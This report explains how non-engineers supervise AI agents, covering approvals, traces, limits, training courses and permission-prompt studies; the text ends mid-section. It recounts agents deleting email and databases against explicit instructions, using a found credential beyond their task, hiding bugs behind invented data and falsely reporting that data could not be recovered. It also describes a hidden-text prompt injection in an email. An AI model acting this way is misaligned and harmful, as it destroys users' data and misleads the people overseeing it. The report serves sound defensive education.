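# Training non-engineers to supervise AI agents

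## What supervising an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by using tools to take actions, such as reading email, editing files, filling in web forms or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which gives its user an answer to act on, an agent acts itself, so the person who set the task becomes its supervisor and has to approve, watch, check or stop the work. At first most of these supervisors were programmers. Since the beginning of 2026 software companies have also sold agents to office staff, so accountants, lawyers, assistants and small-business owners now supervise software whose code they could not read. In this report, a non-engineer is a person without a professional software background, who may be an expert in another field. Research on how well non-engineers supervise agents, and on whether training helps them, is new. Most of the controlled studies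 date from 2025 and 2026, and companies that sell agents ran some of them.

Definitions of "agent" vary. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the word for a model that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal instead of following a fixed script. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, uses "workflow" for systems in which a programmer has set the order of the steps in code. Someone can inspect a workflow once, before anyone uses it, but an agent chooses its steps as it works, so its supervisor has to do most of the inspecting during or after the task.

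### The working loop

Suppose an office manager comes back from leave to 600 unread messages and types one line asking her agent to clear her inbox and book her trip to the Lisbon conference. The agent first plans to list the unread messages, archive the newsletters, reply where needed, find the conference dates, compare flights and hotels, book them, and add the trip to her calendar.

The agent then makes a tool call, which is a request for another program to perform a single action. The agent's language model cannot open a mailbox itself, so it writes a request in a set format, here a search for unread messages, and ordinary software around the model runs the search. Engineers call this software the harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes it as the scaffold through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools, keeps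 track of its work and produces effects outside itself.

The mail program returns a list, the harness passes it to the model as more text, and the model uses everything it now has to choose its next step. One message gives the conference dates as 12 to 14 May, so the agent searches for flights. It finds nothing affordable on the 11th, so it tries the evening of the 10th. Sometimes a result shows that information is missing. In Anthropic's example, an agent is handling a batch of travel receipts when the expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive.

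The agent keeps notes as it works, such as the dates, the budget and the list of messages it has dealt with. It needs them because a model can hold only so much text at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, summarizes a long session when that space runs short, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If the office manager wrote in her first message that nothing from the auditors should leave the inbox, the agent might lose that rule while working through 600 emails. Claude Code has a file of standing instructions for such rules.

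According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the cycle repeats until the model judges that it has finished or needs something from the user. Developers can add a hard stop, such as a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that one instruction from the user set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. An early mistake can affect all of them. If the agent takes the dates from last year's invitation, the flight, the hotel and the calendar entry will all be wrong but consistent with one another. As of February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still listed recovery from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading AI systems had difficulty with.

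### The five jobs of the supervisor

Supervising this loop comes down to five jobs: setting the task and its limits, approving actions, watching, checking the result, and stopping or undoing.

The office manager's one-line instruction leaves most of the task unspecified. "Clear" could mean archive, answer or delete. A more careful version would tell the agent to archive newsletters, draft replies without sending them, leave the auditors' messages alone and spend no more than €900. She can also restrict what the agent can access, which limits it even if it misunderstands her. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can read or edit only the folders and connected services the user has opened to it, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026). The reviewer in News Anyway's *ChatGPT Work Small-Business Tasks* (2026) connected Gmail to OpenAI's office agent for one task and disconnected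 it straight afterwards.

Limits exist to prevent overreach, which is when an agent takes an action beyond the task the user assigned. For example, a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to Lisbon and clear her inbox. The only affordable flight clashes with a client meeting, so the agent cancels the meeting, and the client receives a cancellation in her name. This helps her get to Lisbon, but she didn't ask for it. The agent overreached even though no attacker was involved and nothing malfunctioned.

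Users usually approve an agent's action through a permission prompt, a message that lets them allow or deny one action before it runs. The office manager might see a request to pay an airline €312 for a non-refundable ticket. Many products let her decide beforehand which actions require a prompt. In Anthropic's example, a user always lets the agent read the calendar but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. A prompt protects her only if she reads it, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to prompts when a task needs dozens of them. The prompt also has to appear when it is needed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, points out that an agent told to ask before consequential actions may have trouble telling which actions are consequential. Cancelling a meeting can matter much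 more than archiving a newsletter, though each takes one click.

To watch the work, the supervisor depends on the trace, the record of the agent's steps that the product shows to the user. In the example, it might have a line for each message the agent archived and each flight it compared. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (Willison, 2026) includes screenshots of a real trace. Willison, a software developer, had asked Cowork which of his unpublished blog drafts were closest to ready. The window showed a progress list with ticks down the side and, in the middle, an expandable panel with the raw command the agent had run to find recently changed files. Willison noticed an odd file path in that command and inferred that the agent was probably running in an environment sealed off from the rest of his computer. Most office managers would not understand the command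 and could follow the work only through the ticks.

Supervising an agent includes watching for prompt injection, which is text placed in a document, web page or message to make an agent follow someone else's instructions. One of the 600 emails looks like a hotel offer. Near the bottom, in white text on a white background, it contains an instruction for any AI assistant to forward the latest travel confirmations to an outside address. The office manager would not see the instruction if she opened the email, but the agent reads it along with everything else. If the agent complies, the trace may show one forwarded message among several hundred harmless steps.

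When an agent tells a user that it has cleared her inbox and booked her trip, she has to check whether this is true. People tend to accept an automated system's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. If she only reads the agent's summary, she may not learn until she reaches the airport that her return flight left the day before. But rereading all 600 messages would take her longer than the agent saved. She should aim for what researchers call appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, she might leave the newsletters archived but reject the hotel because it is forty minutes from the venue.

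Supervising an agent takes some knowledge of where its output is likely to be wrong. Willison's agent found 46 recent drafts, ran 44 searches of his site to see which he had already published, and recommended three. One of the three, an upgrade guide, had already appeared in a software project's documentation, and he had never meant it for the blog. The agent had run the search he asked for, but only he could have known that searching his site would not show where the guide had appeared.

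The last job is to stop the agent and undo its actions when necessary, and stopping it is the easier part. In Claude Code, pressing a single key cancels the action in progress, and the agent waits for a new instruction. Whether an action can be undone depends on what it affected. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic states that this cannot cover actions on remote systems. The office manager can move archived messages back into her inbox, but she cannot unsend a reply or get the €312 back from the airline. Protection against deletion has sometimes come after an accident. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had recently added it to its agents' safeguards after a user accidentally removed files.

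*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mainly argues that how much of each job falls to the user is a design decision. It orders agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer, and argues that a developer can build the same capable model into a product at any of these levels. As a collaborator, the office manager might choose the hotel while the agent sorts the mail, and take over either task when she likes. As an approver, she would hear from the agent only when it was stuck or needed a password or her consent to a payment. As an observer, she would have an activity log and an emergency off-switch, which would be her only way to correct the agent. She would no longer approve anything, so she would have to catch problems by watching and checking that she could otherwise have caught when giving approval.

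### How the job reached office workers

The AI agents now sold for office work developed from tools for programmers. Claude Code, released in 2025, ran in the terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands. According to Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), people who had never opened a terminal began using it to organise folders, remove duplicate files and write spreadsheet formulas. Some companies built their own agents for staff. In August 2025, Anthropic cited Block, a financial services firm whose agent let non-technical employees query its data systems in ordinary language.

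Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026, presenting it as a way for "anyone—not just developers" to work with Claude as programmers already did. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reported that the company described it as a move from conversation to delegation. Willison judged it to be essentially the same agent as Claude Code, with a less intimidating interface and a protective sandbox already set up, so users did not need to know what a sandbox was. Users no longer needed software knowledge to start the agent, but it could still do much the same things to a folder of files.

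At launch, only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use Claude Cowork, according to *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic had opened it to business customers and subscribers on its $20 plan. Microsoft made Copilot Cowork generally available in June, according to *Microsoft makes Copilot Cowork open to everyone* (Moore, 2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work on 9 July.

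The work people give agents changed as the users did. Anthropic sampled 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026 and had an automated system sort them by type. Business operations, such as merging status updates or reconciling spreadsheets, made up 33.4% of the sessions, writing and slide decks 16.4%, and software development 8.7%. These shares come from one vendor's sample and don't show how many people supervise agents, but surveys suggest that only a minority do. The Irish Times' *‘AI should give us more room for the human’* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only a quarter of UK adults used AI daily for their jobs, mostly for searching, summaries and emails. It also cites a Microsoft report in which 16% of AI users were advanced users of agents who had also rebuilt their working routines around them.

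### Domain knowledge and software knowledge

A supervisor may understand the work an agent is doing but not the software it uses, or the reverse. An office manager knows that a letter from the auditors cannot wait, that the hotels near the venue sell out by March, and that her director will refuse a forty-minute layover. She may not know whether "delete" in the mail tool also empties the bin, or whether connecting her calendar lets the agent change entries or only read them. A programmer from the IT department could answer both questions in a minute, but might let the agent archive the auditors' letter without realizing it was urgent.

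The largest body of data on the subject links success more closely to domain knowledge than to occupation. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task at hand. The study's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices when it mishandles a case at month-end. A session counted as a "verified success" if the transcript held hard evidence of success, such as a passed test or the user's explicit confirmation. Sessions by users rated as novices met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The difference between occupations was much smaller.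 In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

These numbers are weaker evidence about supervision than they seem. Anthropic sells the product, and the non-engineers studied had chosen to use a programmer's tool, so they are hardly typical office staff. The model rated users' expertise by whether they gave precise directions, asked for the work to be verified and corrected the agent. Good supervisors do these things, so the finding is partly that people who supervise closely get better results, whatever they know. Success here means that users got what they set out to get. The researchers could not see what happened after a session ended, and they did not measure whether anyone had stopped a harmful action during it.

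That gap matters because the five jobs require different mixes of the two kinds of knowledge. Setting the task and checking the result depend mostly on knowing the field, at least when the supervisor could have produced the result herself. Approving, watching and undoing more often depend on knowledge of software, such as what a command will do, what a connection exposes and which changes are reversible. Willison could read the trace himself, but he thought it unfair to ask people who cannot program to watch it for signs of prompt injection.

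## What a supervisor needs to know about how agents work

A supervisor needs to know much less about software than a programmer does. An agent may disregard a written instruction or, in a long session, lose it altogether. It cannot reliably tell the material it is working on from instructions addressed to it. Its report on its own work can be false. The accounts and passwords it can use determine how much damage it can do, and some of that damage is irreversible. An agent that does one task well may fail at another that looks just like it.

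Each of these facts should change something the supervisor does. Much of the evidence for them comes from people who lost data, or nearly did, and wrote about it. Their accounts show what can go wrong but not how often, because few people write about tasks an agent completed without trouble.

### Instructions and enforced limits

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox for weeks and had come to trust it with small tasks. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting messages without her approval.

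*Quoting Summer Yue* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Yue's post with a screenshot of her exchange with an agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on her keep list. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

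Yue's instruction was text that the model took into account along with everything else it had read. The mail program would have accepted a delete request whether or not she had agreed to it. An enforced limit, by contrast, sits in the software between the model and the tool. That software refuses the request, or holds it until the user answers, whatever the model has written. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses the incident to make this distinction and adds that a person may step in too late once an agent is running on its own.

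OpenClaw does have enforced limits. Its documentation describes one setting that blocks all commands on the user's computer, allows only listed ones, or allows everything, and another that controls when the agent must ask first. According to a May 2026 version, the default for a single trusted user was to run commands without asking for approval, which OpenClaw described as intentional. That version dates from about three months after the incident, so Yue's copy may have behaved differently. But typing "confirm before acting" to an agent with this default would not have changed the setting.

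The same distinction may explain why her messages failed to stop it. Tom's Hardware reported that readers told Yue that OpenClaw is hard-coded to recognize a plain "stop" message. If they were right, the software would have acted on that word alone, but a longer sentence such as "Stop don't do anything" may have reached the model as more conversation.

For each limit, a supervisor should ask what would happen if the agent ignored it. If the office manager from the earlier example tells her agent to spend no more than €900, it could still overspend. Giving it a prepaid card with €900 on it enforces the limit. If she wants the agent to draft emails but not send them, she can look for a way to connect the mailbox without permission to send. If the product has no setting for a limit she cares about, she has to withhold the access instead. She should also find the stop control before the task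 starts and try it from the device she will have with her.

Yue attributed the lost instruction to compaction, the automatic summarizing of a session that has grown too long for the model. Her small test inbox never triggered compaction, but her real one did. HackerNoon gives the same explanation and adds that without the constraint, the agent fell back on its main goal, a clean inbox. This diagnosis was made from outside the software, without an investigation, but it matches Anthropic's warning about long Claude Code sessions.

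A long task is therefore riskier than the same task split into pieces. The office manager could have her agent handle 50 messages at a time, starting each batch in a new session with the rule about the auditors. Putting the rule in a file of standing instructions would protect it from compaction, but the agent could still fail to follow it.

### Text that the agent reads

Enforced limits matter even more when someone else is trying to direct the agent through a prompt injection. The model receives the user's request, the emails and the results of its own searches as one run of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and ends, but a model that has learned to follow written instructions cannot reliably treat a passage purely as information. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, the company trains its models to refuse injected instructions and scans untrusted content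 for them, but the chance of an attack is still not zero.

Anthropic gives two conditions that must hold at the same time for an injection to succeed. The agent must be able to read information from outside the user's trust boundary, the set of sources she considers safe and under her control. It must also be able to take actions that could harm her. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for a summary of her emails, and one of them contains an order to transfer $1,000 to an attacker's account. If the agent can read that email but cannot make payments, the transfer cannot happen. More generally, Anthropic claims only that attacks become "more difficult" when one of the conditions is missing.

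Willison had published a three-part version, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. The parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker whose text reaches an agent with all three can use the agent to steal the data. The trifecta is about theft, so it leaves out injected orders to delete files or pay an invoice, which Anthropic's second condition covers. But it draws attention to sending information out, which users may not think of as dangerous. Someone who would never let an agent access her bank account might let it reply to email, share a document or open any web page, and each of these can send private text to a stranger.

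An email agent that can send messages has all three parts as soon as the user connects it. The mailbox is private, anyone who knows the address can send text to it, and the agent can reply. A supervisor can remove one of these parts, though she can't make the model immune. The office manager might let the agent that reads her inbox only write drafts, and use a separate session without access to her mail to search for flights.

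She also needs to know what some security features don't cover. Cowork tasks run in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, which keeps the agent's code away from her computer and the company network. Anthropic explains that this isolation does not limit what the agent reads or does through the accounts she has connected. Customers can also restrict Cowork's network access, but those restrictions do not apply to its web search, page-fetching tool or connections to other services.

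### The agent's account of its own work

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who start software companies, but he does not write software for a living. In a later SaaStr article, he calls himself a "non-developer" and says he lacks a traditional engineering background. Fortune (2025) presented the case as a software engineer's experiment, but Lemkin's own description is more accurate. Although he knows the software business well, he resembles the office staff who now supervise agents more closely than anyone else in these cases does.

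In July 2025 Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from descriptions in ordinary language, and for the first week he was enthusiastic. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that on 18 July he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of a program works. Then he found that it had deleted his live database, which by SaaStr's count held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. He had declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

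The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible. This was false, and the rollback worked. This part of the incident bears most directly on how far a supervisor can believe an agent. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr later reported that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it had answered a question about recovery without the information it needed.

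A language model writes a report the way it writes anything else, by producing text that fits the conversation, and it can do this fluently even when it has no facts to go on. The harness may keep an accurate log of every tool call, but the model writes the closing message that the user reads, and that message can differ from the log. Lemkin came to believe that agents make things up to please their users. That could explain the invented test results, but it is a poor explanation for the false claim that his data was gone. A supervisor who doubted only good news from her agent would still have believed that claim.

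The agent's apologies deserve the same caution. It wrote that it had "panicked" and made a catastrophic error, and when Lemkin asked, it rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. News outlets repeated these lines widely because they read like a confession. But a model asked to explain itself will write a plausible explanation, and the user can't tell from the claimed panic or the score what caused the deletion.

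The remedy is to check wherever the action took effect. The office manager can look up her booking on the airline's site, open her sent folder and look in the bin. If something has gone wrong, she should read the vendor's help pages or contact its support staff before she believes what the agent says about recovery, and certainly before she lets it attempt a repair. Checking takes time. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, Lemkin advises people never to trust an agent's claim that a feature works until they have tested it. He thinks a serious app takes a month to build, with 60% of that time spent on testing.

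Most of the detail in this case comes from Lemkin himself, but Replit's response supports the outline of his account. Within 72 hours its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, make restoring easier and add a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the plans but noted that customers still had no way to enforce a freeze.

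### Access and recovery

The version of the app that Lemkin was experimenting with shared a database with the live version, so the agent could reach real records whenever it worked on a draft. Replit's decision to separate the databases addressed this. Lemkin had assumed they were already separate.

In April 2026 Crane, the founder of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, discovered a similar gap. Unlike the office manager, he runs a software business. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how an agent in Cursor, a programming tool, was working on a test copy of the company's system when it met a login problem. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a credential that would let it do so, found one in an unrelated file, and sent the request. The volume held the live database,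 and the deletion took nine seconds.

The credential was an API token, a string of characters that one program uses to log in to another. PocketOS had created it for adding and removing web addresses, and Crane did not know that it could also delete databases. The hosting company, Railway, gave its side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). The token carried the widest access Railway offers, and Railway's system accepted the request as it would have accepted one from an engineer's own script. Services generally check whether a token is valid for an action, not why somebody created it.

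Crane and Railway, who each had a reason to blame the other, disagree about who was at fault. Crane wrote that no Railway token could be narrower, while Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds but concedes that the sign-up steps did not make clear which one to choose. A supervisor doesn't need to settle the dispute, because both sides agree that the token could do far more than the job it was for and that its owner couldn't tell. PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, and when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the ones it had broken. Crane concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

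The case also shows that the same action can be reversible by one route and final by another. A person who deletes a volume in Railway's dashboard has 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used the API, the interface meant for other programs, which deleted the volume immediately and offered no way to undo it. PocketOS's backups seemed to have vanished as well, so Crane restored a copy that was three months old. Rental customers were arriving to collect cars for which he had no bookings, and he spent the day helping the rental firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

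A supervisor can't infer from using the software herself which protections will apply to an agent. Protections in Cowork also vary with how the agent acts. It asks before permanently deleting a file in every mode, but Anthropic warns that when it controls the mouse and keyboard directly, it works without the permission checks that govern its other tools.

Before starting a task, the supervisor should list everything the agent could change, which may be much more than she is asking it to change. Anthropic sorts an agent's tools into those that read and those that write, and considers those that write riskier. A tool's technical name can hide which kind it is, and Yan notes that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description fully cover what it does. The four categories Yan used in a study of non-engineers work well as plain questions: can this agent spend money, send or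 publish something, delete something, or see private information?

The answers suggest practical steps, several of which Anthropic recommends to Cowork users. Supervisors can give the agent its own folder, keep passwords and tokens out of any file it can read, and choose carefully which browser tabs are open while it works. They should keep backups of important files where the agent can't access them, and it is worth restoring a file once before an emergency. They should avoid scheduling unattended tasks that send messages or buy things, and should switch to approving each action when a mistake would be hard to undo.

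### Uneven ability

After the deletion, Lemkin built five apps that his company put into use. According to his guide, charts, attractive pages and basic database functions went better than he expected. Email, which he had thought would be simple, caused problems in all five apps. Connections to mailing services dropped, and scheduled messages stopped going out. Logins through outside accounts such as Google or LinkedIn were also unreliable. A supervisor who judged the agent by its charts would have overestimated how well it handled email.

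One likely reason is that tasks that look alike on the screen can differ greatly in how they work. A chart mostly has to work once, whereas a scheduled email depends on an outside service accepting the connection every day. The other two cases also involved differences that were easy to miss. As far as Yue could see, her two inboxes differed only in size. Abdelwahab remarks that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even where the software treats them the same, and that an agent often doesn't know this.

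Lemkin's list is one user's experience of the tools of 2025, and it is becoming outdated, since he has written that they became far more capable after late 2025. A supervisor should keep the habit of judging an agent separately on each kind of task, and again after the vendor changes the model.

An assistant who asks before deleting 50 emails can be expected to ask before deleting 5,000, but an agent may not. This complicates the common advice, which Anthropic also gives, to begin with lower-stakes tasks and build trust gradually, "like you would with a new colleague". Yue did this for weeks, but it gave her no assurance that her agent would ask before a larger deletion. A better trial would use a full-size copy of the real material and give the agent no access to the original.

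### What published courses teach

AI literacy courses aim to teach people to use AI systems and judge their output. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) compares university courses and frameworks for students outside computer science and finds that they consistently emphasize breadth over technical depth. At the University of Texas at Austin, students complete assignments without programming and finish with a written project on the ethics of an AI tool. A Yale course explains the technology through analogies and demonstrations. Shehu argues that students who never build or test a system may struggle to tell fluent output from valid reasoning.

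Shehu's own course at George Mason University goes further. Its students build AI systems, and for the midterm they run an experiment on chatbots meant to teach them that a fluent explanation can rest on invalid reasoning. That is good preparation for reading an agent's report. But Shehu designed the course she recommends, and much of its technical content, such as training a neural network to classify images, would not have helped Crane find out what his token could delete.

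Two frameworks for a wider public have a similar emphasis. Anthropic's AI Fluency framework names four competencies: delegation (deciding what to hand over), description (explaining what one wants), discernment (judging what comes back) and diligence (taking responsibility for how it is used). The US Department of Labor's AI literacy framework of February 2026 has five content areas: understanding AI principles, exploring uses, directing AI effectively, evaluating its outputs and using it responsibly. Both cover setting a task and checking the result. Neither has a separate heading for what an agent can access, which limits the software enforces, or how to stop and reverse an action. A teacher could cover these topics under diligence or responsible use, but would have to know to include them.

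Stanford Continuing Studies' *Supervising AI Coding Agents* comes closer to teaching what a supervisor needs. The two-day workshop, in November 2026, is for beginners and intermediate learners and costs $530 plus subscriptions. Its tools include Replit and OpenClaw. Participants compare the output of different agents, pick out unreliable code and decide when the work is good enough to use. The course description mentions confident mistakes, apps that seem to work until they fail, exposure of personal data, and "API key hygiene", which is care with credentials like the one that PocketOS left in a file. It does not mention prompt injection, recovery after a harmful action, or the loss of instructions in long sessions, though the class may well cover more than its description. The course is also about software, so someone whose agent books travel would have to adapt much of it. None of these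 course descriptions includes evidence on whether people supervise better afterwards.

A non-engineer does not need some of what such courses teach, such as how to read code or how engineers train a model. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they should not expect to validate every command, and advises them to watch for files or websites they never mentioned and for a task that grows beyond the request. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells agents to people who cannot read commands, but the three incidents give it some support. Yue knew how language models work, and Crane could read the command that deleted his data, but each seems to have lacked a fact about the setup: Yue that nothing enforced the confirmation, and Crane that the token could delete a database. Lemkin lacked a similar fact about his shared database, which an engineer could have explained to him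 in a sentence.

Building software for other people is an exception. Lemkin warns that agents take security shortcuts without telling the user, and that someone who does not understand security will not know which ones. After building five apps, he advises other non-developers to have an experienced security developer review everything once an app is in use.

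## Approving actions one by one or by rules set in advance

For most office users, the permission prompt is the last chance to prevent a harmful action. A supervisor can answer each prompt as it arrives or set rules in advance that allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. Researchers have tested both methods and found that people approved many actions they had good reason to refuse.

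### What a prompt shows

In programmers' tools, a prompt usually shows the command the agent proposes to run, which may reveal little about what the command will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of "cargo build", a routine command that assembles a program from its parts. Strangers may have written some of those parts, and one could contain a script that reads the user's private login key and changes her settings. The prompt would show "cargo build" whether or not the script was there.

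Another of their examples is "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever the file setup.py contains. A programmer could open the file and read it first, but the prompt shows only its name. In a third case, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers, to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched for the result. It also included an option to stop being asked about "sed -i", the part that rewrites a file. A user who chose that option would have given standing permission for a command that can rewrite other files, although she had asked only to replace one word.

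Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. In 158 reports, harm had occurred. The others described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses without proven harm. The researchers counted problems with the user's review of actions as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, actions had been approved automatically, for instance because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had given the user too little information to decide. Some reports involved both problems.

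An uninformed approval can cause lasting harm. Among the cases of actual or demonstrated harm, 42% involved files outside the project the agent was working on. Among reports that made clear whether the user could recover what was lost, 40% described losses that were at least partly permanent. These percentages reflect what people chose to report, mostly on a website for programmers, so they don't measure how often approval prompts work as intended. A model did much of the sorting, though the researchers reviewed its labels.

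The effects of a command often can't be determined until it runs, so a prompt can't always list them in advance. Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system that lets the command run but holds its changes in a temporary area. The user sees which files changed and decides whether to keep the changes. This works for files but not for emails or payments.

Approval prompts for office work can be clearer because many of the actions can be described in everyday words. An office manager who reads "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35" knows what will happen, provided the description is accurate, but she still has to check whether she asked for it.

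### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

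The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands through its automated review, in which a model rather than the user decides whether an action may run, and the model blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. The model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the model allowed, which leaves 110 that neither blocked. Adding the testers' refusals to the model's would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

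Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering many permission prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track the same people as they tired. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers who saw the command early still missed it.

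There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Anthropic sells the automated review that did so well, and published the result in the announcement that made it the default for many customers. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Someone paid to complete a coding exercise may reasonably assume that the organizers have made it safe, and might be more careful with her own company's database. On the other hand, at work she would face prompts all day, often with a deadline.

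The study also used commands, so its 13.6% is not an estimate for an office manager reading plain sentences about flights and invitations. Relying on her for prompts that show commands would still be unwise, because she would have to recognize danger in text she cannot read, and people hired for a coding study mostly failed to recognize it.

### What approval rates can and cannot prove

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had reported 93% in March 2026. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users are clicking by reflex.

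The approval rate alone cannot show this. Suppose users answer 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are dangerous, and approve 97% of them. They reject 3,000 prompts. If they catch 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did, only about 14 of those rejections stop something dangerous. Users reject the rest for other reasons, perhaps because the agent picked the wrong file or because they changed their minds.

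If the same users caught all 100 dangerous prompts and nothing else changed, their rejections would rise from 3,000 to about 3,086, and their approval rate would fall from 97.0% to 96.9%. The difference would be hard to detect from the approval rate alone. The rate of one dangerous prompt in 1,000 is an assumption, but even if one in 100 were dangerous, catching them all would lower the approval rate only to about 96.1%.

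The swapped command gives direct evidence because the researchers knew which prompt the tester should have refused. A company could test whether its own staff read prompts in the same way, using a harmless imitation of a dangerous request. It would learn very little from counting how often staff click "allow".

Anthropic also compares prompts to approve single actions with plans. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with. A user may reject one because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how much danger users notice either.

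Plans may still suit a non-engineer better than approval prompts do. An office manager who reads "cancel Thursday's client meeting" in a list of proposed steps can object without knowing anything about the calendar software. She sees the step once, before the work starts, alongside the goal it is meant to serve. But the agent may not keep to the plan she approved, so she would still want an enforced limit on anything she could not undo.

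### Rules for a whole kind of action

If people miss dangerous requests in a stream of prompts, it seems sensible to let them set rules in advance, when they have time to think. Many programmers already set such rules, but mostly to avoid prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed anything written in a language such as Python, which in Anthropic's view is practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

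A rule set for one job also stays in force for the next. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, the programming tool that Crane's company used, who turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Yan tested rules on people more like the office manager. In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service, left out anyone who worked in the software industry, and analysed results from 113 participants. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel tasks. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for those tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Every prompt described the action in plain words and gave the amount, recipient or data involved, so participants did not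 have to interpret commands.

Yan compared three designs:

- In the first, 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- In the second, 44 people had the help of a model that had sorted the actions beforehand. It let eight run and passed ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. It could not block anything itself, unlike the automated review in Anthropic's experiment.
- In the third, 35 people began by setting one rule for each of Yan's four categories: spending, sending, deleting and private information. They could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

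People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those with the sorting model and 39.6% for those with rules. All three groups let the assistant complete most of the necessary work, so the first group did not do better simply by refusing everything. After Yan corrected for the number of comparisons, the gap between rules and case-by-case approval remained statistically reliable, but the gap between rules and the sorting model did not.

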